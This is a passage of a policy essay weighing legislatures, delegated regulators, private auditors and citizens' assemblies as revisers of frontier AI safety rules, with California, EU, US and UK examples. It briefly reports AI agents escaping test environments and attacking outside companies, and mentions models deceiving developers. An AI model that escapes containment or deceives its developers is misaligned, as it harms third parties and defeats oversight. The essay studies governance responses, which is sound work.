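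Still, the democratic argument gives future people some protection. If voters have a right to decide now because their predecessors left them the choice, they can hardly claim a right to take it away from their successors. A legislature can restore a rule it has loosened, but no later vote can undo some of the disasters that loosening it might cause. Equality is therefore a reason to be more cautious about irreversible risks than the current majority might want.

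### Voters who are not paying attention

Voters' lack of technical knowledge is a weaker objection to giving legislatures this power than it seems, because voters don't set thresholds. Hardly any voter could explain the difference between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, but voters choose representatives, who have staff and can call witnesses. A person can also have a sound view on whether to accept a 1% chance of a thousand deaths without knowing how a model is trained.

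Accountability is the weaker part of the case for legislatures. An elected body answers to the people exposed to AI risks only if some of them notice what it does. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue in *Democracy for Realists* (2016) that voters mostly don't notice, that they vote largely by group loyalty, and that when they punish governments, it is often for events no government controls, such as droughts. The companies that benefit will remember a legislator who weakens the definition of a "large frontier developer" in committee, but that legislator runs almost no risk of losing an election over it.

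The premise therefore holds better for prominent decisions than for obscure ones. Whether a government can shut down a dangerous model can decide votes, but the wording of a definition usually doesn't unless a newspaper or a campaign group makes it an issue. This is a problem for the democratic argument because so much of a rule's effect depends on such wording.

### Whom the public trusts

Polls measure whether people believe an institution is legitimate, and they show little confidence in government or companies to handle AI well. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports an August 2024 survey of 5,410 American adults, in which 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. Of the roughly 1,000 AI experts whom Pew surveyed separately, 53% held the same view. Among the public, 59% had little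 or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

Public trust in national AI regulation varies greatly by country. In the spring of 2025, Pew asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. In India, 89% did, compared with 22% in Greece. Americans split almost evenly, with 44% trusting the United States and 47% not.

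Gallup came closer to asking who should hold the power. In spring 2025 it asked more than 3,000 American adults who should create the rules for companies that build AI, allowing more than one answer. Of those surveyed, 54% chose government, 53% chose companies working together, and only 16% wanted each company to make its own rules. Almost all (97%) agreed that rules should exist.

In a broader Pew survey from October 2024, about three-quarters of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest, compared with about a third for elected officials. But only 51% wanted scientists to take an active role in policy debates, while 48% wanted them to establish the facts and stay out. Many people evidently trust scientists more than politicians without wanting scientists to govern, which is close to Estlund's distinction.

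These surveys can't show whether people would rather have Congress or a specialist agency revise the rules, because "the government" covers both. The fieldwork also predates the incidents of 2026, which may have changed opinions about everyone involved.

### California's first attempt

California's lawmakers have argued since 2024 about who should revise frontier AI rules, and they have changed their answer several times. Their first bill, SB 1047, would have delegated much of that power. It would have required developers to write safety protocols before training, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. It would also have let a state agency update, from 2027, the compute thresholds that determined which models the bill covered. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for industry, open-source developers, and specialists in safety and weapons, would have had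 to approve such regulations before they took effect, according to the bill summary on LegiPlex, a bill-tracking site.

The Legislature thus preferred to delegate, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), Newsom accepted that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill lacked an empirical analysis of how AI systems were developing, and said that any framework had to keep pace with the technology. The bill's updating mechanism was an attempt to do that.

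The veto shows that a legislature does not always decide alone. In California, as in most American states, a governor's signature is part of making a law. The Legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it has not done so for more than four decades. The outcome was democratic, since voters elected both the governor and the legislators, but a single official stopped a rule that majorities in both houses wanted.

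Newsom then appointed a working group of academics, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Senator Scott Wiener wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, to carry out the report's recommendations. Defenders of legislatures say the work should be divided this way, with researchers advising and politicians deciding.

### The power that lawmakers took back

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 gave California's elected Attorney General the power to redefine "large developer". The Attorney General could adopt a new definition by regulation by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. Until then, a threshold of 10^26 operations would apply. The Attorney General had to consider international standards and comments from academics, industry and the open-source community, and to prefer definitions that outsiders could verify. Developers with modest resources, or well behind the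 frontier, could be added to the definition only if the Legislature passed a new law, even if the Attorney General thought them dangerous.

Lawmakers deleted this power in amendments of September 5, 2025, and instead told the Department of Technology to send them recommendations once a year. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in an analysis for its September 11 hearing that the changes were meant "to address opposition concerns". The same amendments dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

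This was formally a victory for the democratic argument. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that no change to the definitions could now take effect without a vote of elected members. But principle seems unlikely to have been the motive, since the opponents who objected to the Attorney General's power presumably expected the Legislature to use it less. The procedure was also hurried. The committee met six days after the amendments were dated and warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. That left little time for the open deliberation on which Waldron's defence of legislatures depends.

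The advisers' remit is narrow. The California Department of Technology may recommend changes to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", and it must follow any federal definition as far as that fits the law's purposes. If Congress adopted a much higher threshold, the department would have a legal reason to recommend moving towards it. The first report is due on January 1, 2027, and the State of California's *Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* page gives no end date for the reports.

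Sam McCandlish's disclosure about Anthropic's training compute illustrates a drawback of the change. If Anthropic counts compute as the law does, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 fell below California's threshold, and Anthropic had no legal duty to publish a transparency report when it released them. Under the July draft, the Attorney General could have lowered the threshold by regulation, because Anthropic is well funded and at the frontier. Under the law as passed, somebody has to notice the problem, write a bill, win a majority in each house and get the governor to sign it. The department stopped accepting public comments on the definitions on June 1, six months before McCandlish spoke.

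Supporters of SB 53 can reply that lawmakers meant it to be a first step. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may entrench bad policy and late ones may leave people unprotected. SB 53 makes companies disclose how they manage risks and report serious incidents, so that lawmakers know more when they next decide. This is a good answer to Brennan's complaint about incompetent decisions if the evidence arrives and someone acts on it.

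### The autumn of 2026

The state began considering changes to its AI safety laws before lawmakers could use that evidence. The Office of Emergency Services' first summary of incident reports is due on January 1, 2027. By September 2026, the public had learned from other sources that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and attacked outside companies. On September 18, Newsom signed an executive order requiring the Government Operations Agency to consult national experts and submit recommendations on amending the laws by November 16.

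The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* could not change the law, since only the Legislature can amend a statute, but it set the agenda. It required the agency to consider placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories, having them verify companies' safety documents, requiring a "kill switch", and widening the list of incidents that companies must report. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules*, notes that two years earlier Newsom had vetoed a bill that included a kill switch, and attributes his change of position to growing public alarm.

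The item about incidents exposes a gap in the yearly review that SB 53 requires. The Department of Technology can't propose a new definition of a "critical safety incident", because that definition isn't on its list. The definition needed revising because lawmakers had narrowed it. The July 2025 draft covered any loss of control over a model that caused financial or property damage, while the September version covers only loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. A company whose agent escaped and hacked another business without hurting anybody would have had to report it only if the incident fitted another category, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe. Lawmakers loosened the definition in 2025 with little public attention, and the governor asked for a stricter one a year later, when the issue had national attention.

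This is some evidence that elected officials answer to the people exposed, at least when those people are frightened. It also shows that they answer to current and prospective voters. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that Newsom is widely expected to run for president, which would give him reason to care about voters in the other 49 states. People abroad had no such influence over him.

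The agency published its report on November 18. Professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, along with former Google and Twitter executive Jason Goldman, served as outside advisers. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state set baseline safety standards, which companies now write for themselves. It also recommends shortening the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and requiring developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

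The order had asked about technical feasibility and likely effectiveness, which are proper questions for experts. The report went further on recursive self-improvement. It proposes that the state have the authority to cap automated AI research once the research creates a material risk of catastrophe, but advises against imposing a cap immediately. *Newsom: call a special session on AI safety*, a campaign page from AI Special Session, quotes that advice and rejects it, arguing that by the time the danger is clear it may be too late. The two sides partly disagree about how fast AI is advancing, which experts can help with. They also disagree about how much risk should count as "material", and on that question the four advisers' opinion deserves no more weight than anyone else's. The sequence was at least right, since the report went to elected politicians as a recommendation they could refuse.

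### The legislation promised for January

Newsom's term ends in January 2027. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has called the report a starting point and promised to work quickly with the Legislature, saying that companies "do not get to grade their own safety". A new governor and a partly new Legislature will therefore pass the new rules. This strengthens the democratic argument, because a newly elected government will have a recent mandate from voters who had heard about the incidents.

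On December 1, Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report and that he planned an executive order to let agencies begin administrative work on laws that had not yet passed, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026). This early work would not bind anyone, but it would make it harder for legislators to reject the laws, because officials would already have started preparing to carry them out.

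The December 7 bill on self-improvement would move the power again, to the Office of Emergency Services, whose director the governor appoints. In 2025 the Legislature would not let an elected Attorney General redefine "large developer" once a year. If it passes this bill, an appointed official could change the cap on self-improvement every quarter. The Legislature could take the power back, as Dahl required, but only by passing another law, which the governor who appointed the official could veto.

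## Regulators acting on delegated power

California's bill on self-improvement would let an official change a cap that legislators had enacted. This is delegation, in which a legislature gives another body the power to make or change rules on its behalf. Legislatures often delegate. Agencies write most limits on air pollution and most standards for aircraft, because the work is continuous and few politicians could do it. Delegation can combine experts' knowledge with the legislature's authority, provided the legislature can still control what the agency does.

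### Why a legislature struggles to check its own agency

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal gives a task to an agent who knows more about it and may want something different, as when a car owner hires a mechanic. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, applies the standard terms "information asymmetry" and "preference divergence" to regulators, because an agency knows more than the legislature and may come to pursue goals other than its public purpose. A legislature that delegates because it lacks expertise is also a poor judge of the results.

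The political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran turned this trade-off into a formal model in the 1990s. In a simplified version for a compute threshold, mistakes are measured in powers of ten, so a threshold ten times too high is a mistake of 1, and harm equals the square of the mistake. A legislature that fixes the threshold today must guess what it should be in two years. If its errors average zero and have a standard deviation of σ, the expected harm is σ². An agency that waits until it knows the right threshold, but prefers one *b* powers of ten higher, causes harm of *b*². The legislature should delegate when *b* is smaller than σ.

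Suppose σ is 1, so the harm from keeping the legislature's outdated threshold is 1. An agency that leans towards industry by half a power of ten will set the threshold about three times too high, which reduces the harm to 0.25. An agency that leans by one and a half powers of ten will set it about 30 times too high, which raises the harm to 2.25. In that case the legislature would do better to keep its own threshold.

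Faster technical change makes σ larger, so AI looks like a strong case for delegation. But the model assumes that the legislature knows how far the agency leans, and that a threshold set too high does no more harm than one set too low by the same amount. The second assumption is doubtful for a rule against catastrophes, since a threshold that is too low wastes money, while one that is too high may let through an AI system that kills people. A legislature should therefore tolerate less of a lean than the formula suggests.

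### How legislatures keep control

A law can state the purpose for which an agency may use its power. In the Clean Air Act, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit common pollutants enough to protect public health with an adequate margin of safety, and let the agency choose the numbers. Courts can strike down a limit that doesn't serve that purpose. EU legislators set a tighter condition in 2026, when they let the European Commission lift some AI Act duties from products that other laws already cover. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the change must not reduce the Act's overall level of protection.

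Procedural rules require an agency to publish its plans, consult people and give reasons before it acts. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in 1987 that these rules help legislators as much as the people consulted. Legislators can't watch every agency, but if an agency has to announce a change in advance, companies and campaigners will notice and complain to legislators before it takes effect.

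A legislature with a veto can block a single decision. In September 2016 the European Parliament voted 602 to 4 to reject a delegated act on what sellers must tell people about packaged investments, and the Commission had to rewrite it. Such votes are rare. British ministers make thousands of regulations under powers that Parliament has given them, yet the House of Commons did not reject one for more than four decades after 1979. The US Congress cannot use this kind of veto, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can overturn an agency's decision only by passing a measure that goes to the president, who can reject it.

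Revocation takes back the power itself, which Robert Dahl thought a people must always be able to do. Expiry can end the power on a set date without anyone having to act, but it is a weaker check when the grant renews by default, as the AI Act's five-year grants do. The Commission must report on its use of the power over the compute threshold by about the end of October 2028, and the deadline for opposing renewal is about six months later. If nobody opposes renewal by then, the grant continues until 2034.

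Courts can review whether an agency stayed within its powers and gave adequate reasons, which protects safety rules against careless repeal. In 1981 the American road safety agency scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Supreme Court found the repeal arbitrary in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), because the agency hadn't explained why it did not simply require airbags. Courts can also act against delay. In 2015, in a case brought by Sweden, the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law by missing a 2013 deadline for delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals.

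### Goals and instruments

All these controls work better when the legislature has decided what it wants. *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (1994), by the economists Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer, distinguishes goal independence, where a central bank chooses its own aims, from instrument independence, where it chooses how to reach aims that somebody else has set. The paper recommends instrument independence without goal independence.

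The Bank of England has worked this way since 1997. The government sets the inflation target, currently 2%, and a committee at the Bank sets interest rates to meet it. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor has to write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why. The US Federal Reserve has more say over its goal. Congress asked it for stable prices and maximum employment, among other things, but the Federal Reserve decided in 2012 that stable prices meant 2% inflation.

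For AI, the legislature would decide the acceptable risk, and a regulator would choose the thresholds and test methods that keep risk below it. Proposal A, which would raise the compute threshold tenfold, is a suitable decision for a regulator if the law already specifies how much risk the threshold may allow. If it doesn't, the regulator also has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

The comparison with central banks has a serious weakness, because an AI safety regulator's success is harder to measure. Statisticians publish inflation figures every month, so everyone can see whether the Bank of England is doing its job. Catastrophes are rare, so a clean record is weak evidence that a regulator has met its goal. Suppose a legislature accepts a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 and a lax regulator lets the risk rise to 1 in 100. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is still 0.99^10, or about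 90%, compared with about 99% at the accepted risk. The legislature would have to judge by incidents, test results and near misses, which the regulator understands better than the legislature does.

### Proposal A in Brussels

The EU has given its executive the power that Proposal A calls for. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission must amend the compute threshold by delegated act "when necessary" for it to "reflect the state of the art". The Act's possible reasons for a change include better algorithms, which favour a lower threshold, and more efficient hardware, which favours a higher one. The Commission could therefore cite Article 51 to move the threshold in either direction.

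"State of the art" is also a questionable goal for a safety rule. If the leading companies all train with more compute, a threshold that tracks the state of the art will rise, even though the models it no longer covers are as dangerous as before. The legislators gave the Commission a goal that doesn't define how much risk Europeans should accept.

Under Article 97, Proposal A would go through four steps:

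1. The Commission drafts the change and consults experts designated by each member state. It normally also publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment.
2. The Commission adopts the delegated act and notifies the Parliament and the Council at the same time.
3. The Parliament and the Council have their three to six months to object. If both say early that they won't, the wait ends.
4. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect.

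Proposal A can take effect without anyone outside the Commission voting for it. To block it, the Parliament needs a majority of all its members, 361 out of 720, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against blocking. The Council needs a qualified majority, which a few large countries can prevent.

The Parliament or the Council can revoke the Commission's power at any time, but revocation does not affect delegated acts already in force, according to the European Commission's text of Article 97. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 and Parliament then revoked the power, the higher threshold would stay and the Commission would no longer be able to lower it. Restoring the old threshold would take a new law, which normally only the Commission can propose. Revocation therefore protects only against future bad decisions, so the objection period matters more than it seems to.

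Proposal A would not exempt every model between the two thresholds. The Commission could still designate individual ones, and a model with "high impact capabilities" counts as a systemic risk whatever its compute. But a compute threshold requires developers to notify the Commission. If the threshold were raised, the Commission would have less information and would have to find the dangerous models between the two thresholds itself. That extra work would fall to the AI Office unit that evaluates models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit had 36 staff when its powers to demand evaluations and access to models began in August.

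### A power that nobody has used

The Commission appears never to have used its power over the threshold, which was still 10^25 in the official text as of July 27, 2026. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to a change. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left the threshold unchanged, and it was not among the topics that the European Commission says the scientific panel discussed in November.

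Waiting may have been the better choice, though only by luck. Raising the threshold was the obvious response in April, when tens of models were about to cross it, but Sam McCandlish's disclosure in December showed that a threshold of 10^26 would have exempted most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

Controls on delegated power mostly guard against an agency that does too much and do little about one that fails to act. In the Swedish case, the court could point to a missed deadline. Article 51 could be used to tighten the rules, but it contains no deadline, and the Commission can always say that a change is not yet necessary. The legislators did set a deadline of August 2, 2027 for the delegated acts that would loosen the rules by lifting duties from products.

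The Commission took an easier route to its figure of 10^23 operations for general-purpose models, setting it in guidelines that neither the Parliament nor the Council had a chance to veto. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that used that much compute, and another 126 that possibly did. Guidelines aren't binding, and courts can disagree with them, but companies tend to follow them. An agency that can avoid legislative controls will often do so.

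### American rulemaking after two Supreme Court decisions

Congress has not created a regulator with power over a compute threshold. If it did, Proposal A would probably take much longer in Washington than in Brussels. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments, answer the significant ones and explain its final decision, a process called notice-and-comment rulemaking. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) gives the example of the EPA's limit on fine particles in the air. The agency took three years to change that one number. It processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page introduction to the rule, although the explanation was meant to be concise.

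Much of that paper is a defence against lawsuits, and courts have recently become harder to satisfy. For 40 years after the *Chevron* decision of 1984, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what the law means. If Congress regulated "frontier models" without defining them, judges would decide which models the term covers. Congress can avoid this, because the Court accepted that a law may expressly give an agency the power to define a term. Drafters of an AI law therefore have a strong reason to state that the agency may change the threshold, and within what limits.

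Clear drafting matters even more for large decisions. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court said that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide questions of great economic and political significance. A regulator with only a general duty to keep AI safe would probably lose in court if it limited how much compute companies could spend on AI research. It would need a law that mentioned such limits, whether to set them or to adjust them, as Proposal B does by doubling one. This doctrine keeps large value choices with elected members, as the democratic argument recommends. It also prevents regulators from dealing with a new danger until Congress has described it, and Caputo doubts that Congress can anticipate such dangers.

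The second decision concerns who runs the agencies. President Trump removed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, although the law let presidents dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld the removal six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled the 1935 precedent that had protected such officials. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court counts issuing binding regulations on private parties as executive power, which the president must control. An AI regulator able to change safety rules would be exercising that power.

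The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve on the same day, citing its "distinct historical tradition". Chief Justice Roberts wrote both opinions, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. A new AI regulator has no such tradition. Congress can still give it instruments and a goal, but probably can't give its leaders the job security that lets central bankers ignore a president's wishes. A president who wanted Proposal A could dismiss commissioners who opposed it.

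Roberts argued that voters should know whom to blame when officials use power badly, and a president is easier to identify than a committee. But a presidential election involves dozens of issues, and few people will choose a candidate based on a compute threshold. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, warned that the agencies' powers still exist and now belong to the president.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require a quorum, or a supermajority that includes a commissioner from the minority party, before an agency may act. Either requirement could also keep the agency from tightening a rule in time. Congress could take back the delegated power altogether, but as Gorsuch pointed out, a president would probably veto the bill, so passing it might take two-thirds of both houses. The ruling rests on the part of the federal Constitution that concerns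 the president, so it does not stop states from protecting their own officials.

### What the state laws delegate

New York and Illinois, like California, set the main features of their frontier AI rules in statute. New York created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and let it write regulations to carry out the law. These regulations can fill in details, such as what a report must contain, but can't contradict the statute's definitions.

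Illinois delegates power less obviously, by requiring large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". When the auditing profession revises those standards, the test that developers have to pass also changes, without a vote by the state legislature or a decision by any state official. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency may read the audit reports, but neither writes the standards.

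These state laws delegate the most power to the companies. Each large developer writes its own safety framework and can rewrite it later. In California, a company that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, and it doesn't need anyone's approval. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this kind of law, arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is the usual argument for delegation, and a reasonable one, but here the companies that know more are also the ones the rules are meant to restrain.

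### Britain's undecided question

British politicians are still arguing about whether to create an AI regulator. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18, argued for putting oversight of frontier AI into law. It listed ten gaps in the present arrangements. Several are missing powers that a regulator would need, including legal access to models, independent verification of safety claims, mandatory incident reports and the power to stop a dangerous system. The first gap is the lack of a definition of the harms and the acceptable risks. Under Debelle and Fischer's distinction, Parliament should fill that gap itself before it delegates the other nine.

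The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) had already called in September for an AI Bill and a new regulator. It focused mostly on discrimination, privacy and redress, so the two committees might well want different purposes written into the same law. Ministers had not committed themselves. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to the business committee's chair in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

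### Private rule-writers

Governments also delegate to private bodies, and delays by those bodies can lead legislators to change the rules. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the AI Act. In May 2023 the Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), they missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard. The two organisations had no authority to amend the Act, but EU legislators gave their delay as a reason for postponing its duties on high-risk systems.

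In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, an adviser on California's 2026 safety report, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a more ambitious role for private bodies. Governments would set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy regulation from a licensed regulator, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would monitor the results and withdraw licences from regulators that fell short. This would give private regulators instrument independence, since they would choose the methods but not the goals.

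The scheme would suit frequent, visible harms, such as chatbots giving dangerous medical advice, because a government could count them. It would work poorly for catastrophes. A firm that lets the yearly risk rise to 1 in 100 has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, and being lax makes it cheaper for its customers. The government would have to inspect the firm's methods, which would require much of the expertise it hoped to get from the firm.

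California's SB 813, which the Senate passed by 31 votes to 7, would have a seven-member state commission write standards and private auditors apply them. Auditors would use a minimum standard to test whether an AI system meets state law. Systems that do substantially better could be certified to an advanced standard, but only by specially approved auditors called independent verification organisations. A federal draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have such organisations check large developers twice a year.

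The advanced standards would have to cover whether a system's risk is "appropriate", given its purpose, its users and the harm it could do. The bill doesn't say what level is appropriate, so the commission would decide. Following its standards would be voluntary, and breaking one would not by itself make a company liable. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit would be relevant but not conclusive. These limits make the delegation easier to defend for now. They would matter less if the Legislature later made the standards binding, because the commission would then be revising legal requirements.

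The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill did not say whether the commission had to follow the state's version of notice and comment, and warned that it might create "quasi-regulatory standards" without the usual safeguards. The Chamber speaks for companies that would prefer fewer rules, but the objection is sound, and the Assembly committee's staff suggested tying the standards to the ordinary rulemaking process. The appointments also changed in committee. The governor would originally have picked five of the seven members, but after the campaign group Encode complained, the bill's author gave one seat to the Speaker of the Assembly and another to a Senate committee.

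### Does delegation evade democracy?

The legal scholar David Schoenbrod argued in *Power Without Responsibility* (1993) that legislators delegate to escape blame. They vote for clean air and take the credit, then leave an agency to announce what it will cost. Legislators face the same temptation with AI. They can pass a law against catastrophic risk, leave an agency to decide how much risk is acceptable, and criticise the agency whatever it decides.

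Defenders of delegation reply that the controls on it can make a change more public than a legislative vote would. California's legislators amended SB 53 so quickly in 2025 that some campaigners may not have had time to respond. An agency making the same changes by regulation would have had to publish them, wait for comments, answer those comments and defend its reasons in court.

This reply holds only where the controls on delegated power work. In the EU, either the Parliament or the Council can revoke a delegated power without the Commission's consent, but the power's purpose is loosely defined, because "the state of the art" leaves the Commission to decide how much risk is tolerable. In the United States, Congress can define a power's purpose clearly, but it may need a two-thirds majority to take the power back from a president who wants to keep it. Dahl's condition for legitimate delegation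 is therefore easier to meet in the EU than in the United States, though Americans can vote directly for more of the people involved.

How well these controls work also depends on who uses them. Anyone can comment on a proposed American rule, and campaigns sometimes send a million copies of the same letter. But Caputo points out that an agency's lawyers concentrate on the detailed submissions from regulated companies, because those contain the arguments they will have to answer in court. If a resident writes that Proposal A accepts too much risk, the agency will probably do little more than count the letter.

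## Citizens' assemblies chosen by lot

An agency can use a citizens' assembly, whose members are residents chosen by lot, to find out what most people would think about a question if they had time to study it. It can't learn this from a million copies of the same letter, which are evidence of an organised campaign.

### How an assembly works

EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, ran an assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), it went through five steps:

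1. The national statistics office picked 7,000 addresses at random. Of the people invited, 734 filled in a questionnaire and 177 of those were willing to attend for four days.
2. The organisers held a stratified lottery, a random draw weighted so that the group resembles the population. They set targets for age, sex, education and political views, then drew 40 people.
3. The members heard from AI experts and two members of parliament, and questioned the experts.
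4. They discussed the issues in small groups, under rules about listening and sharing the speaking time.
5. They drafted proposals, voted on which to keep, and edited the final 20 together on a large screen. The organisers published them in a report.

The weighting partly corrects for who volunteers. Graduates made up 44% of the people who answered the questionnaire, 49% of the volunteers and 38% of the final group. But organisers can balance only the traits they measure. About 90% of the people invited never replied, and people willing to spend two weekends talking about AI may care about it more than others.

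Assemblies vary widely in size and length. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) mentions councils of 15 people that meet for a day or two, while France's climate convention had 150 members and seven sessions. In a deliberative poll, a closely related method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, participants hear evidence and talk in small groups but don't write joint recommendations. Researchers survey them before and after, often alongside a control group that doesn't deliberate. Participants usually learn something and often change their minds, according to the studies that *DeliberationBench* (2026) cites.

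### Two arguments for choosing at random

The simpler argument is that a random sample resembles the public, whereas legislatures have a far higher proportion of lawyers and graduates than the population does. An assembly can therefore indicate what the public would think if it knew more.

The other argument is that diverse groups reason well. The political theorist Hélène Landemore made it in *Democratic Reason* (2013), drawing on a 2004 paper by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page. Hong and Page simulated problem-solvers searching for the highest number on a large ring of numbers. Each solver had its own short list of step lengths, tried them in turn, and stopped when none led to a higher number. When solvers worked in teams, one could continue where another had stopped. A random team usually beat a team of the best individual solvers, because the best solvers had similar step lengths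 and stopped in the same places.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem accompanying this simulation was trivial and had no bearing on real groups. The simulation is also a poor model of a dispute about AI rules, because all the solvers agreed that a higher number was better and recognised one when they found it. People who disagree about Proposal A, which would raise a compute threshold tenfold, often disagree about what would make a threshold better. Diversity probably helps more at the earlier stage of noticing problems, since a nurse and a farmer will worry about different things from a software engineer.

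### The Condorcet jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet gave another argument for large groups in 1785. Suppose that a question has a right answer, that an odd number *n* of people vote on it, that each is right with probability *p*, and that their errors are independent. The chance that the majority is right is the sum, for every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, of

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

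where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of *n*. If *p* is above one half, this chance rises towards 100% as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, it falls towards zero.

In an assembly of 101 members who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If each member is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time. Hearings therefore matter a great deal. Evidence that raises each member's accuracy from 45% to 55% makes the majority usually right instead of usually wrong, and misleading evidence can do the opposite.

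Majority voting makes groups of experts more accurate too. If nine experts are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time, so Condorcet's jury theorem gives no reason to prefer 101 residents to nine good experts on a technical question.

Independence is the harder condition to meet, because everyone in an assembly hears the same witnesses. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the briefing is misleading. Each member is right 55% of the time after a sound briefing and 45% after a misleading one. A majority vote of 101 members will then be right about 70% of the time (0.8 × 84% + 0.2 × 16%). Even a million members would be right only about 80% of the time, because the majority would almost always be wrong after a misleading briefing.

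This could easily have happened with Proposal A. Until December 2026, outside experts greatly overestimated how much compute Anthropic used. An assembly they had briefed in November would have believed the new threshold still covered Anthropic's main models, and a larger assembly would have been just as wrong. Lay people also start further behind than experts, as the forecasting tournament showed.

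Value questions may have no right answer, in which case Condorcet's theorem doesn't apply to them. But its formula can also estimate how often an assembly's majority would match informed public opinion. Suppose 55% of the public would oppose Proposal A after hearing the evidence. A random group of 101 people who hear it will then have a majority against the proposal about 84% of the time. If 60% of the public would oppose it, the figure is 98%, and if 52% would, it is only about 66%. An assembly is therefore a good guide to informed opinion only when that opinion is lopsided. Smaller assemblies are less reliable. With 60% of the public opposed, a group of 40, like the Swiss one, would have a majority against only about 87% of the time.

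### Assemblies before AI

In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms. Scientists disputed the risks, and some feared that dangerous microbes might escape. The city council called a halt to the riskier experiments while a review board of residents, including a nurse, a structural engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business, studied the matter. After months of hearings, the board recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead under the federal guidelines, with extra safeguards. The council turned this into law the next month.

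The Cambridge board is good evidence that lay people can understand enough to tighten a technical safety rule without banning the technology. It is weaker evidence for lotteries, because the city manager picked the members. The board also had no power to decide.

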